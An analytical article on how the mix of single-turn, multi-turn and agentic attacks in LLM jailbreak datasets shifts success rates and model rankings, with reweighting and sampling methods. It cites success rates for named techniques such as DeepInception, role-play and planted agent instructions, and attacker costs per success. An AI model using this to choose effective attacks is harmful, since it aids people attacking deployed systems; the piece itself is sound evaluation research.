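Five of the nine models change rank when the mix shifts from 95:5 to 50:50, but the top three keep their places. Gemini 3 Pro drops from fourth to sixth, and Nova 2 Lite rises from sixth to fourth. Nova 2 Lite overtakes Gemini 3 Pro when the single-turn share falls below 80.4%, which is just below the 81% in the 81:19 mix. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off drops from seventh to last.

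The top of the ranking is more stable. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest single-turn rate of all 15 models and the second-lowest multi-turn rate, behind Nova 2 Lite. Nova 2 Lite would overtake Claude Opus 4.5 only if single-turn attacks made up less than about 9% of the dataset, and no other model could overtake it under any mix of the two types.

The mix also affects how large an improvement looks. Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowers its score by about 12 points under the 95:5 mix and by more than 27 under the 50:50 mix. A developer who used a mostly single-turn dataset would underestimate how much reasoning helps in conversations.

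#### Reversals among the other six models

The other six models are four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4. Cisco reports single-turn rates between 2.19% and 3.64% for the Claude models, and multi-turn rates no higher than 16.2%. With equal weights, every Claude model therefore scores below 10%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 13.7%.

With a 95:5 mix, at least one of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, falls behind GPT-5.4. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) reports a single-turn rate of 3.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, which makes its overall score 4.2%, compared with 3.8% for GPT-5.4. This reversal is weak evidence because the two models' single-turn rates differ by less than one point, which is within the margin of error for 2,006 prompts each.

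The reversal between GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 Mini, is larger. Pini Shvartsman's blog post *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* lists a combined resistance score of 89.1 for Mini. Together with the 12.2% multi-turn rate in the Cisco report, this implies a single-turn rate of about 9.6%. The full model does better under the 95:5 mix, at 3.8% against Mini's 9.7%, but Mini does better under equal weights, at 10.9% against 13.7%. The order flips when single-turn attacks fall below about 65% of the dataset.

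The Mini calculation combines a March leaderboard score with a May report, so the two figures might come from different test runs. But Shvartsman's figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 match the report's rates after rounding, which makes a mismatch less likely.

### What differs between Cisco's two tests

Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn success rates don't isolate the effect of conversation, because the attacks differ in more than the number of turns. Their harmful goals don't appear to be matched, since Cisco's leaderboard sorts single-turn prompts into 21 types of content and multi-turn attacks into 96 topics. Some of the gap between the rates may therefore come from what the attacks ask for.

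The Nova results make this likely. All three Nova models fail 26 to 35 points less often in conversation than on single messages, so SiliconANGLE's statement that success rates climb sharply across every model is wrong for these three. If both tests pursued the same goals, a multi-turn attacker could open with the best available single message and continue only if it failed, which should work at least as often as the single message alone. The single-turn prompts are probably harder to resist for some other reason. Conley and Chang chose their prompts partly for their high success rates, so the single-turn set may contain techniques that work especially well on Nova.

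The multi-turn attackers also had more chances, since they could get several replies and a single-turn prompt gets only one.

The meaning of "conversation" in the report is also unclear. The multi-turn success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and each model has about 97 conversations, with an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation. These numbers would fit a design where each conversation groups five attacks on one topic, one for each of the five strategies on the leaderboard. If so, the attacks in a conversation are separate attempts, and the 81:19 mix describes Cisco's data better than the 95:5 mix.

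Conley and Chang used the existing success labels in Cisco's data without rechecking them. They give no figures for agreement between judges, so a difference in how the judges treated long and short exchanges could also affect the gap. They tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells a security product, AI Defense, and its summary of the report argues that protection has to move outside the model and says the findings should inform products like AI Defense. High failure rates support that argument whichever model they belong to, so Cisco's interest is a reason to be cautious about how high the rates are, but less of a reason to doubt the ranking of the models.

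Neither test includes agentic attacks. Conley and Chang acknowledge that their collection may have too many attacks that are "easier to operationalize as prompts" and too few that involve tools or long tasks. Dataset builders are rarely this direct about how ease of writing may have influenced what they collected, but Conley and Chang don't estimate the size of the effect.

#### Mixes inside a stratum

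The same formula applies within each stratum. Among topics with at least 50 multi-turn attacks across all the models, success rates ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder. Replacing murder items with bomb-threat items would, on average, lower every affected model's multi-turn success rate without making any model safer. These rates come from only 54 bomb-threat attacks and 75 murder attacks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is too large to be mostly chance.

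Average success rates varied less across the five conversation strategies, from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. For these models as a group, the choice of topics could therefore change the multi-turn score much more than the choice of strategies.

Success rates also vary among single-turn techniques. The most successful in Cisco's set, which Cisco calls Imposter AI, worked 37.5% of the time, more than 14 percentage points above the tenth most successful. A dataset's makers could change the single-turn success rate considerably by adding more attacks that use one technique, even while keeping the share of single-turn attacks fixed.

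### When an average includes requests with no attack

A plain harmful request takes even less effort to produce than a template attack, and models usually refuse it, so including such requests in an average can lower the score. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured this effect in October 2026. They tried eight attack methods on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with 50 requests from a version of AdvBench without near-duplicates, and also sent the same requests unmodified.

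They judged the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier gives each reply a risk score. A larger version of Qwen3 rates how specific and convincing each reply is.

| Judge | Eight attacks | Unmodified requests | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 68.3% | 12.7% | 62.1% |
| Trained classifier | 20.0% | 1.3% | 17.9% |
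| Qwen3 | 26.8% | 8.0% | 24.7% |

With keyword matching, adding the unmodified requests lowered the average from 68.3% to 62.1%. The formula gives the same result, since the attacks make up eight ninths of the larger set and the plain requests one ninth:

(8/9 × 68.3%) + (1/9 × 12.7%) = 62.1%

The drop is modest because unmodified requests make up a small share of the items. If they made up 90%, the average would be 18.2%, even though the attacks would work as often as before. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an average over attacks measures something different from an average that also includes unmodified requests. Both can be useful if the people who publish them explain which cases they included.

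The choice of judge can reverse the direction of the effect. Attacks that translate a request into a less widely spoken language succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching but only 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge, because many of the replies neither refused nor answered the request. Removing these attacks would lower the average success rate from 68.3% to 64.4% under keyword matching and raise it from 26.8% to 30.3% under the Qwen3 judge. So we sometimes need to know how the judge scores an overrepresented technique to tell whether it makes a system look more or less safe.

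A large enough share of one template could also change which model looks safer. Under the Qwen3 judge, the eight attacks succeeded an average of 47% of the time against Vicuna and 23% against Qwen3 8B. But DeepInception, a template that puts the request inside a science-fiction story, worked on 50% of requests to Qwen3 8B and 32% of those to Vicuna. If the other seven attacks split the rest of the dataset equally, Vicuna would look safer once DeepInception made up more than 62.5% of it.

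This calculation shows how one template could change a ranking, but the threshold is approximate and might differ if the test were repeated. The DeepInception rates come from 25 successes out of 50 and 16 out of 50, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full experiment. They also gave the attacks different numbers of attempts and used a Qwen3 model both to help create some attacks and to judge them.

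### How a new dataset version can look like progress

Developers often compare a new model's score with an older model's. If the dataset has changed in the meantime, the new score may be lower even though the model is no safer. Suppose that a dataset has n items and a score of S, and that its makers add m items on which the attack success rate is a. The score changes by

m/(n + m) × (a − S)

Adding attacks that succeed less often than the current average lowers the score. The more of these attacks are added, the closer the score moves to their success rate.

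In the earlier example, System A fails on 60 of the 1,000 original attacks, for a score of 6.0%. Suppose the makers then add 1,000 plain requests, and A fails on five of them. Its score falls to 65/2,000, or 3.25%, which is misleading because the system hasn't changed.

Now suppose the developer releases a new version of A that is worse on the difficult strata. It fails on 45% of the conversations instead of 40%, on 55% of the agentic attacks instead of 50%, and as often as before on everything else. On the enlarged dataset it has 18 + 36 + 11 + 5 = 70 failures, for a score of 3.5%. The published score would fall from 6.0% to 3.5%, although the new version is no better on any type of attack and worse on two.

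The change in the score can be split into a part due to the system and a part due to the mix. Let p and a be the old shares and success rates, and p′ and a′ the new ones. Then

S′ − S = Σ p′_k (a′_k − a_k) + Σ (p′_k − p_k) a_k

Here the plain requests are a fourth stratum whose old share is zero. The first sum, the effect of the system, is +0.25 points because the new version is worse. The second, the effect of the mix, is −2.75 points. They add up to −2.5 points, which is the apparent improvement. Demographers use a similar calculation to find how much of a change in the death rate comes from a change in the population's age distribution.

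The developer has to run the old system on the new dataset to get the success rate on new items that the calculation requires. If the old system is no longer available, the developer can compare results on only the items that appear in both versions of the dataset, as long as the new system wasn't trained on them.

A composite index has the same problem when its makers add or replace a component. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced such an index in December. The index combines four public tests with the company's own test, which uses common attack techniques, and also rewards models for answering harmless requests. If the company later added an easier test, every model's score could rise even though no model had changed. OpenAI avoids this for GPT-5.4 Thinking by reporting results for difficult prompts and simulated conversations in separate tables, so adding items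 to one set doesn't affect the score on the other.

#### Attacks that stop working

Scores can also fall on a fixed dataset when developers learn to block its attacks. If a share q of the items no longer works on any system, each overall score equals the score on the remaining items multiplied by 1 − q, and the differences between systems shrink by the same factor. If nine tenths of the dataset had stopped working, two systems that fail on 30% and 20% of the remaining attacks would score 3% and 2%, and the gap would be easy to dismiss as noise.

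The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recently tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Publicly available attacks that try to hijack an agent never succeeded against it. When CAISI used adversarial red teaming with repeated attempts, GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American models. GLM-5.2 would have received a perfect score on a dataset made only of the public attacks, despite its remaining weakness.

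## How to reweight a dataset to a stated mix of attacks

A developer can recompute an overall score for a different mix without collecting new attacks, as long as the dataset has some items in every stratum. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but deciding which mix the score should represent is harder. The new weights also usually make the score less precise.

### Stating what the score measures

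Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of some underlying quantity, and they want researchers to define that quantity first. Their definition is called a probabilistic threat model, and it has three parts:

M = (s, 𝒟, C)

The success criterion s is an ideal rule that returns 1 if a response to a seed prompt counts as undesirable behaviour and 0 otherwise. 𝒟 is a probability distribution over goals. C stands for the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information, and whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target itself or must use another model.

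For the airline's chatbot, s might be the company's policy on what the chatbot may write. 𝒟 might assign 60% probability to refund fraud and 1% to rude poems, and C might limit the attacker to the public website. A real test only approximates this model, because it uses a fallible judge in place of s and the dataset's seed prompts in place of 𝒟.

Chouldechova and colleagues define a distribution over goals only and take the attack method as given. A target mix also needs a distribution over techniques, which is an extension of their model. Let Q(t | P) be the probability that an attacker with goal P uses technique t, where a technique can be a whole conversation or a planted document. The quantity to estimate is then

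α = Σ_P Σ_t 𝒟(P) Q(t | P) Pr(s = 1 | P, t)

If we group the techniques into strata, this becomes Σ W_k a_k, the target score from the previous section, where W_k is the total probability of the techniques in stratum k and a_k is the success rate within that stratum.

### Choosing a target

One possible target is observed attack traffic, where W_k is the share of real attacks on the product that belong to stratum k. A company can estimate these shares by labelling a sample of its logs. The estimate will miss attacks that nobody recognised, which may include some of the most successful ones.

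Outsiders have much less data to work with. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

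*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate how much effort it would take to carry out each harm requested in two public logs of chatbot conversations, on a scale that goes up to 5. The ratings averaged 1.35 and 1.13 in the two logs, and about one and a half times as high in four common benchmarks. They measure the effort of acting on an answer, not how many attackers use conversations or target agents. But they suggest that benchmarks contain too many harms that are hard to carry out, at least compared with what people ask chatbots for. The paper also found that models refuse requests for these harder harms more reliably, so this imbalance would make a model look safer.

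Teams often give each stratum an equal share when they don't know the mix of attacks in real traffic. This keeps a large stratum from dominating the results, but the weights depend on how the team defines the strata. If a team with three strata splits agentic attacks into planted instructions and harmful requests from the user, the agentic share rises from a third to a half, although neither the attacks nor the system has changed.

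A third target is expected harm. If f_k is the share of attacks that belong to stratum k, and h_k is the average harm when one of them succeeds, then

W_k = f_k h_k / Σ f_j h_j

The score is then the share of the potential harm that attackers would achieve. This fits Maple and colleagues' definition of risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of a harmful outcome. One way to estimate h_k, from Chen and colleagues, is to multiply the severity of a harm by the probability that the user could carry it out with the model's answer. Both ratings are rough, though, and a severity of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2. Nguyen and colleagues warn that combining severity, compliance and cost in a single number can hide what each contributes.

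The fourth target gives all the weight to the worst stratum, the type of attack that succeeds most often. A weighted average can't exceed its largest component, so the true success rate in this stratum is an upper limit on the score for any mix of the same strata. The measured rate tends to be too high because the highest of several noisy estimates is often high partly by chance, especially when it comes from a small stratum.

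The table applies these targets to the two systems from the previous section. The traffic shares are invented. The harm row assumes that a successful multi-turn attack does twice as much harm as a successful single-turn attack, and that a successful agentic attack does 20 times as much harm as a single-turn one.

| Target | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Agentic | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
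| Dataset mix | 90% | 8% | 2% | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| Observed traffic | 94% | 5% | 1% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Expected harm | 76% | 8% | 16% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 30.7% | 17.7% |
| Worst stratum | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 25.0% |

System A looks safer when attacks are weighted to match the dataset mix or observed traffic. System B looks safer with the other three targets, though only barely when the target is expected harm.

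### Should anyone correct for cheap attacks?

The best argument against reweighting is that attacks that are easy for researchers to produce are also easy for attackers to produce. If real attackers mostly paste prompts they found online, a dataset full of such prompts resembles the real threat, and giving more weight to rare, laborious attacks would make the score less realistic.

Some evidence supports this view. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, points to abundant real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, while researchers publish powerful algorithmic attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), a paper about attacks on image classifiers, argues that researchers who study the worst case should not neglect simple, likely attacks, and that a system has to withstand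 simple attackers before it can withstand sophisticated ones who have the same options. Both papers predate today's chatbots and agents, so they are only indirect evidence about the attacks those systems face.

Attackers' costs make the argument more precise. The cost per success is again the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. At the illustrative prices used earlier ($1, $25 and $100), a success against System A costs $50 with single-turn attacks, $62.50 with multi-turn attacks and $200 with agentic ones. Against System B, it costs $12.50, $125 and $400. An attacker who wanted only the cheapest success would use single-turn attacks against both systems and would find B easier to attack, which matches the ranking under the dataset's mix.

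But attackers and researchers don't pay the same prices. A real attacker doesn't need to build a test environment, since the company already runs the real inbox or shop. If planting an instruction costs the attacker $5 per attempt, a success costs $10 against A and $20 against B. The cheapest way to attack A is now agentic, at $10, and the cheapest way to attack B is still a single message, at $12.50. The objection therefore seems stronger for conversations, which take time whoever holds them, than for planted instructions. (These figures treat the success rate across many items as the chance that any one attempt works, which is optimistic for an attacker with a single difficult goal.)

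Weighting attacks by frequency also gives a different mix from weighting them by harm. A bank might face a thousand copied jailbreaks for every planted instruction, but lose more money to the planted instruction. The bank should weight attacks by frequency to estimate how often its system fails, and give more weight to the harmful ones to estimate how much it could lose.

A company's logs show what people tried against the defences in place at the time. If the company then blocks most of the common single-turn attacks, determined attackers will presumably move to whatever still works, and the shares in the old logs will no longer describe their attacks. A target mix based on traffic therefore needs regular updates, and a team worried about determined attackers has good reason to look at the worst stratum as well.

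Another approach is to estimate the attacker's spending directly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calculates how many dollars an attacker can expect to spend before finding a jailbreak that works on at least a set fraction of the requests in one area of harm. The estimate depends on the price of each query, the share of candidate jailbreaks that work, and how much testing the attacker needs to confirm that one is reliable. This measure suits attackers who keep searching until something works. But it still depends on the mix of attacks, because adding weak candidates to the pool lengthens the search and makes the system look better defended.

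### Post-stratification step by step

Survey researchers often face a similar problem. If a poll reaches too many older people, they calculate the average answer for each age group and combine the averages according to each group's share of the population. This is called post-stratification, because the researchers apply the strata after collecting the data. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, sets out the general form, and for a dataset of attacks it has three steps:

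1. Compute the success rate a_k in each stratum.
2. Multiply it by the target share W_k.
3. Add the results.

With equal shares, this gives System A a rate of (2% + 40% + 50%)/3 = 30.7%. The calculation requires only a success rate for each stratum, which *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) notes is convenient in medical trials. Published rates are therefore enough, as they were for Cisco's models.

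Giving each item in stratum k a weight of

w_k = W_k / p_k

produces the same score. The stratum has n p_k items, so its weighted successes add up to n p_k × (W_k/p_k) × a_k = n W_k a_k, and dividing by n leaves W_k a_k. Here are the weights for the dataset of 1,000 attacks and equal shares:

| Stratum | Items | Weight per item | System A's successes | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 900 | 0.37 | 18 | 6.7 |
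| Multi-turn | 80 | 4.17 | 32 | 133.3 |
| Agentic | 20 | 16.7 | 10 | 166.7 |

The weighted successes add up to 306.7 out of 1,000, or 30.7%. One more successful agentic attack would raise the score by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points without weights.

#### Strata defined by more than one feature

A team may want to match a target mix of goals as well as forms of attack. According to *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for survey weights, post-stratification requires the joint distribution of all the features and enough items in every cell. Three forms of attack and ten kinds of harm make 30 cells, and the 20 agentic attacks would average two in each of their ten cells. Surveys have the same problem. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) reports an example with a sample of 2,002 in which most cells were empty or sparse.

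Gelman describes the usual practical solution, known as raking. The researcher adjusts the weights to match the target shares for forms, then for harms, and repeats until both match. Raking needs only these separate shares, but it doesn't guarantee the right share for each combination of form and harm. The score can still be wrong if, for example, agents are especially vulnerable to fraud and the target contains more agentic fraud than the raked dataset does.

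#### Use in red teaming

No published red-teaming study appears to have post-stratified an attack success rate to a stated target mix, though one may have done so under another name. Cisco's leaderboard comes close. It gives single-turn and multi-turn resistance equal weight, which is the same arithmetic with two strata.

The closest formal use of reweighting with language models may be *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which predicts a model's score on a new programming benchmark from its results on an old one. It trains two neural networks to estimate how probable each prompt is under each benchmark, then weights the old results by the ratio of these probabilities, called an importance weight. W_k/p_k is the simple version of this ratio for a few separate strata. Programming benchmarks have no attackers who adapt, so the method could work on them and still fail on attacks.

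### How much precision the weights cost

Gelman's paper opens with the sentence "Survey weighting is a mess", and one reason is that it is hard to calculate the uncertainty of a weighted score. A common rule of thumb, usually credited to the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the effective sample size as

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the actual number of items. For the three weights in the table it is

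1,000² / (900 × 0.37² + 80 × 4.17² + 20 × 16.7²) ≈ 141

So the reweighted dataset of 1,000 attacks is about as informative as 141 equally weighted ones. The rule assumes that individual results vary equally in every stratum, which isn't true here, because System A almost always resists single-turn attacks and resists only half of the agentic ones. The standard error can be calculated directly from

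SE² = Σ W_k² a_k(1 − a_k) / n_k

For System A this gives 4.2 points, compared with about 0.6 for the unweighted score of 6.0%. The 20 agentic attacks account for four fifths of the variance, so collecting another thousand single-turn attacks would hardly reduce it.

With equal shares, B's standard error is 3.6 points. The gap between the systems is 13.0 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10.7, so B still comes out ahead, but the lower end of the interval is only about 2.3 points. This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. If both systems tend to fail on the same attacks, comparing them item by item would reduce the margin of error.

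An error estimate that ignores the weights can be seriously misleading. In a simulation based on a survey of New Yorkers, Gelman reports a true standard error of 2.2 points for one question, while a formula that ignored the weighting gave 1.2. Unlike pollsters, dataset makers can choose the target shares and so know them exactly. If they instead estimate the shares from a sample of logs, the sampling error adds to the total error.

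The formula also understates uncertainty when a small stratum has no successes. If all 20 agentic attacks had failed, a_k(1 − a_k) would be zero, and the stratum would seem to add no uncertainty. The exact binomial method that Kaur recommends for such cases gives a 95% upper limit of about 14% for the true success rate. With a target share of one third, the stratum could raise the score by up to 4.6 points.

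*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a system's performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The standard errors above refer to the wider population. If a team cares only about these 1,000 attacks, its uncertainty would be smaller and would come only from randomness in the system's answers, but its score would not apply to any other attacks.

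### Ways to make the estimate more stable

#### Downweighting duplicates

After grouping the near-duplicates, an auditor can give each item in a group of m a weight of 1/m, so that the group counts as one attack. This matters most in strata with large weights. Suppose that 11 of the 20 agentic attacks are near-copies of one another and that 8 of the 11 succeed against System A, along with 2 of the other 9. Counting every item gives the earlier success rate of 50%. Counting the copies as a single attack gives (8/11 + 2)/10 = 27%, which lowers the score with equal shares from 30.7% to 23.1%.

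Downweighting duplicate prompts assumes that the copies represent one situation and that nobody meant their number to carry information. If the target is observed traffic and attackers constantly paste the same prompt, that prompt should have a heavy weight. The weight should still come from the traffic logs, because the number of copies in a dataset mostly reflects how its makers worked.

Related attacks lower the precision even when they aren't near-copies. If the attacks in every stratum came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a group, the effective sample size would fall from 141 to about 74. Kaur calls this kind of correction a first-order approximation and prefers to model the correlation directly.

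#### Capping weights

Survey researchers often set a maximum weight so that a few responses can't dominate the result. A cap of 5 would lower the weight of each agentic attack from 16.7 to 5. System A's standard error would then fall from 4.2 points to 2.8, but its score would also fall from 30.7% to 24.8%, because the cap would change the mix from equal shares to 43% single-turn, 43% multi-turn and 13% agentic. The cap would therefore add a bias of 5.9 points, which is larger than the standard error it was meant to reduce.

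Little (2007), in *Comment*, a reply to Gelman, criticises capping for this reason. Little argues that researchers should leave the known population shares as they are and instead improve their estimates of the averages within strata. The same applies to attacks once a team has chosen its target mix. A cap makes the system look safer whenever the attacks with the largest weights also succeed most often.

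#### Merging and pooling small strata

A simple way to stabilise a small stratum is to merge it with a similar one. Together, the multi-turn and agentic attacks succeed 42 times out of 100 against System A. Giving the merged stratum a share of two thirds produces a score of 28.7% with a standard error of 3.3 points. Little points out that merging assumes the average is the same in each merged cell. Here the measured rates are 40% for multi-turn attacks and 50% for agentic ones. With only 20 agentic attacks, the difference could easily be chance, but so small a sample isn't good evidence that the rates are equal either.

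A hierarchical model is a compromise between merging strata and keeping them separate. It treats the true success rates as draws from a common distribution and moves each measured rate some of the way toward the average. In the simplest version, the estimate for stratum k is

λ_k a_k + (1 − λ_k) μ, with λ_k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n_k)

where μ is the average over the strata, τ² is the variance of the true rates between strata, and σ² is the variance of a single result. As *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) explains, the amount of movement depends on the size of the cell and on these two variances. The team then multiplies the adjusted rates by W_k and adds them as before.

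Suppose a company tests a dozen kinds of agent environment. The average success rate is 30%, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across environments. If 10 of 20 attacks succeed in one environment, λ is 0.44 and the adjusted rate is 39%. If 100 of 200 succeed, λ is 0.89 and the adjusted rate is 48%, because a larger stratum's own results get more weight.

This can help when agentic tests are expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends such models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and notes that one task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run. NIST used related models to analyse 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates were similar to those from simpler methods and had narrower margins of error, but they required more assumptions.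 Neither source shows that the method works for attack success rates weighted to a target mix.

Pooling biases estimates toward the average. If the true rate in the small environment is 50%, the adjusted estimate will be about 11 points too low on average. This is a serious drawback in safety testing, where the purpose may be to find the one environment that is much weaker than the rest. The result also depends on which strata the model treats as similar. Pulling the agentic rate toward the single-turn rate, which is only 2% for System A, would be hard to defend. Luettgau and colleagues add that users have to choose prior distributions and check that the model has fitted properly. Three strata provide very little data for estimating τ², so the choice of prior could largely determine the answer.

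#### Trying several targets

If a team can't agree on a target, it can calculate the score for several. For System A, the targets in the earlier table give scores from 4.4% to 50%, a range so wide that one overall score would tell a reader very little. For some decisions, though, an approximate target is enough. The earlier threshold of 77.8% single-turn attacks assumed that the other attacks kept their 80:20 split. Weighting the gap between the two systems in each stratum shows that, for any split, A has the lower overall rate if

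6W_1 > 20W_2 + 25W_3

This is true whenever single-turn attacks make up more than 81% of the target mix and false whenever they make up less than 77%, however the rest is divided. The team only has to decide whether the share of single-turn attacks for its product is above or below that range.

These limits treat the measured rates as exact. With the expected-harm target, B leads by 1.1 points with a margin of error of about 5, so the systems are effectively tied. Even the 25-point gap on the worst stratum has a margin of about 29 points, because each system faced only 20 attacks there. Using a range of targets also assumes that one of them is suitable, and a team could leave out the target on which its system does badly.

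### What weights cannot repair

No weight can make up for an empty stratum, because W_k/p_k would require dividing by zero. Little writes that the method "totally fails" in this case. The data can still bound each system's score. If the dataset had no agentic attacks and the target gave them a third of the weight, System A's score would be (2% + 40%)/3 = 14.0% if none of the missing attacks succeeded and 47.3% if all of them did. System B's score would be between 9.3% and 42.7%. These ranges mostly overlap, so the dataset couldn't show which system was safer. A hierarchical model could predict the missing results, but the prediction would depend entirely on the assumption that agentic attacks behave like the others, so a better answer requires new agentic attacks.

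Reweighting also can't correct for unrepresentative items within a stratum. Gelman notes that post-stratification treats the data as a simple random sample within each cell, and attack datasets are rarely collected that way. For instance, the 80 multi-turn attacks, which succeed 40% of the time, might all be short conversations by crowdworkers, while the target is experienced attackers who would succeed 70% of the time. This error lowers the score by 2.4 points in the original dataset, where multi-turn attacks have an 8% share, and by 10 points when all strata have equal shares. Reweighting can therefore make a score less accurate if the small strata contain easy or outdated attacks, and the standard error doesn't reflect this.

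## How to collect the attacks that weights cannot supply

A team with no agentic attacks, or only twenty, has to collect more and decide how many attacks of each kind to buy. If it splits the money equally among the kinds, it will buy thousands of single-turn attacks that add almost nothing to the precision of the score. Survey statisticians have a standard rule for dividing a budget among strata with different costs, and it applies to attacks with a few changes.

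### Dividing a budget when costs differ

Suppose that the team has already chosen its target shares W_k, and write σ_k = √(a_k(1 − a_k)) for the standard deviation of the results in stratum k. The variance of the weighted score is then, as before,

V = Σ W_k² σ_k² / n_k

and the total cost is B = Σ c_k n_k, where c_k is again the cost of one usable item.

One more item in stratum k lowers the variance by about W_k²σ_k²/n_k² and costs c_k. If a dollar lowers the variance more in one stratum than in another, the team should move the dollar there. At the best split, W_k²σ_k²/(c_k n_k²) is therefore the same in every stratum, which gives

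n_k ∝ W_k σ_k / √c_k

Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, proves the same rule with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The product of the variance and the budget is at least (Σ W_k σ_k √c_k)², and this split reaches that minimum. The smallest possible standard error is therefore (Σ W_k σ_k √c_k)/√B, so halving it takes four times the budget.

Under the rule, a stratum gets more items if it counts for more, gives more variable results or costs less per item. Because the rule uses the square root of the cost per item, a stratum whose items cost a hundred times as much gets a tenth as many, other things being equal. An equal split of money would give it a hundredth as many.

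The table applies the rule to equal target shares, a $10,000 budget and the earlier illustrative prices of $1, $25 and $100. It uses System A's success rates of 2%, 40% and 50%, which give standard deviations of 0.14, 0.49 and 0.50.

| How the team divides the budget | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Agentic | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 3,333 | 133 | 33 | 3.2 points |
| Equal numbers | 79 | 79 | 79 | 2.7 points |
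| The rule | 184 | 129 | 66 | 2.5 points |
| The rule, assuming σ = 0.5 everywhere | 625 | 125 | 63 | 2.6 points |

Under this rule, about 2% of the money goes to single-turn attacks, 32% to conversations and 66% to agentic attacks. A team that split its money equally among the three would need about $16,000 to get the same precision.

The resulting dataset is still 49% single-turn attacks, although the target share is a third. Its unweighted average score would be about 23%, compared with 30.7% for the target mix. The team therefore still has to weight the results after using the rule to choose which attacks to collect.

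The last row assumes the largest possible standard deviation in every stratum and loses almost nothing, because the extra attacks it buys are cheap. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* proves that a similar flat region exists near the optimum for a family of survey designs. This is useful for a dataset that will test many systems. For System B, with success rates of 8%, 20% and 25%, the rule would buy about 411, 121 and 66 attacks, so the number of expensive attacks hardly changes.

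### Pilots and minimum numbers

Nobody knows the success rates before running attacks, so the usual advice is to start with a pilot. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes this for language models. The tester asks each question a few times, estimates how much the results vary, and uses the remaining queries on the questions whose results vary most.

Small pilots can mislead badly when the results are only successes and failures. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, gives the probability that all m results in a pilot agree as

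a^m + (1 − a)^m

If single-turn attacks succeed 2% of the time, a pilot of 20 attacks has a 67% chance of producing no successes. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and a team that followed the rule literally would collect no more single-turn attacks.

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) simulated this problem with five strata whose error rates ran from 2% to 35%. Compared with allocating samples by the true standard deviations, treating a small pilot's estimates as exact multiplied the mean squared error by 3.8 to 37.9, while sampling every stratum equally multiplied it by only about 1.4 to 1.5. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) also found that an equal split can beat an allocation based on a small pilot, particularly when outcomes vary by similar amounts within each group.

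Because the last row of the table loses so little, it seems safer to assume σ = 0.5 until there are enough results to show otherwise. The pilot is still worth running to measure the other unknown, the cost of an attack that passes the team's checks.

For experiments with two groups, Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) observations out of n. Applied loosely to the 379 attacks that the team would buy under the rule, this gives a pilot of about 52 attacks, or 17 of each kind, costing about $2,100. The team can keep the usable ones for the final dataset, so it doesn't lose all of that money.

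A minimum number of attacks per stratum is also useful because the rule optimizes only the precision of the overall score. For the invented traffic mix of 94%, 5% and 1%, it allocates about 4,330 single-turn attacks, 161 conversations and 16 agentic attacks. The overall standard error is then 0.30 points, but the margin of error for the agentic success rate is about 25 points. Requiring at least 50 agentic attacks would narrow that margin to 14 points and raise the overall standard error slightly, to 0.37. But those attacks would take half the budget, so the minimum makes sense only if the team wants the agentic success rate for its own sake.

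*A Problem in Optimum Allocation* formalises this by finding the most precise overall estimate for a given cost while keeping the error in each stratum's own estimate within a set limit. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend minimum quotas, because optimising a single average can leave too little money for groups that matter for safety.

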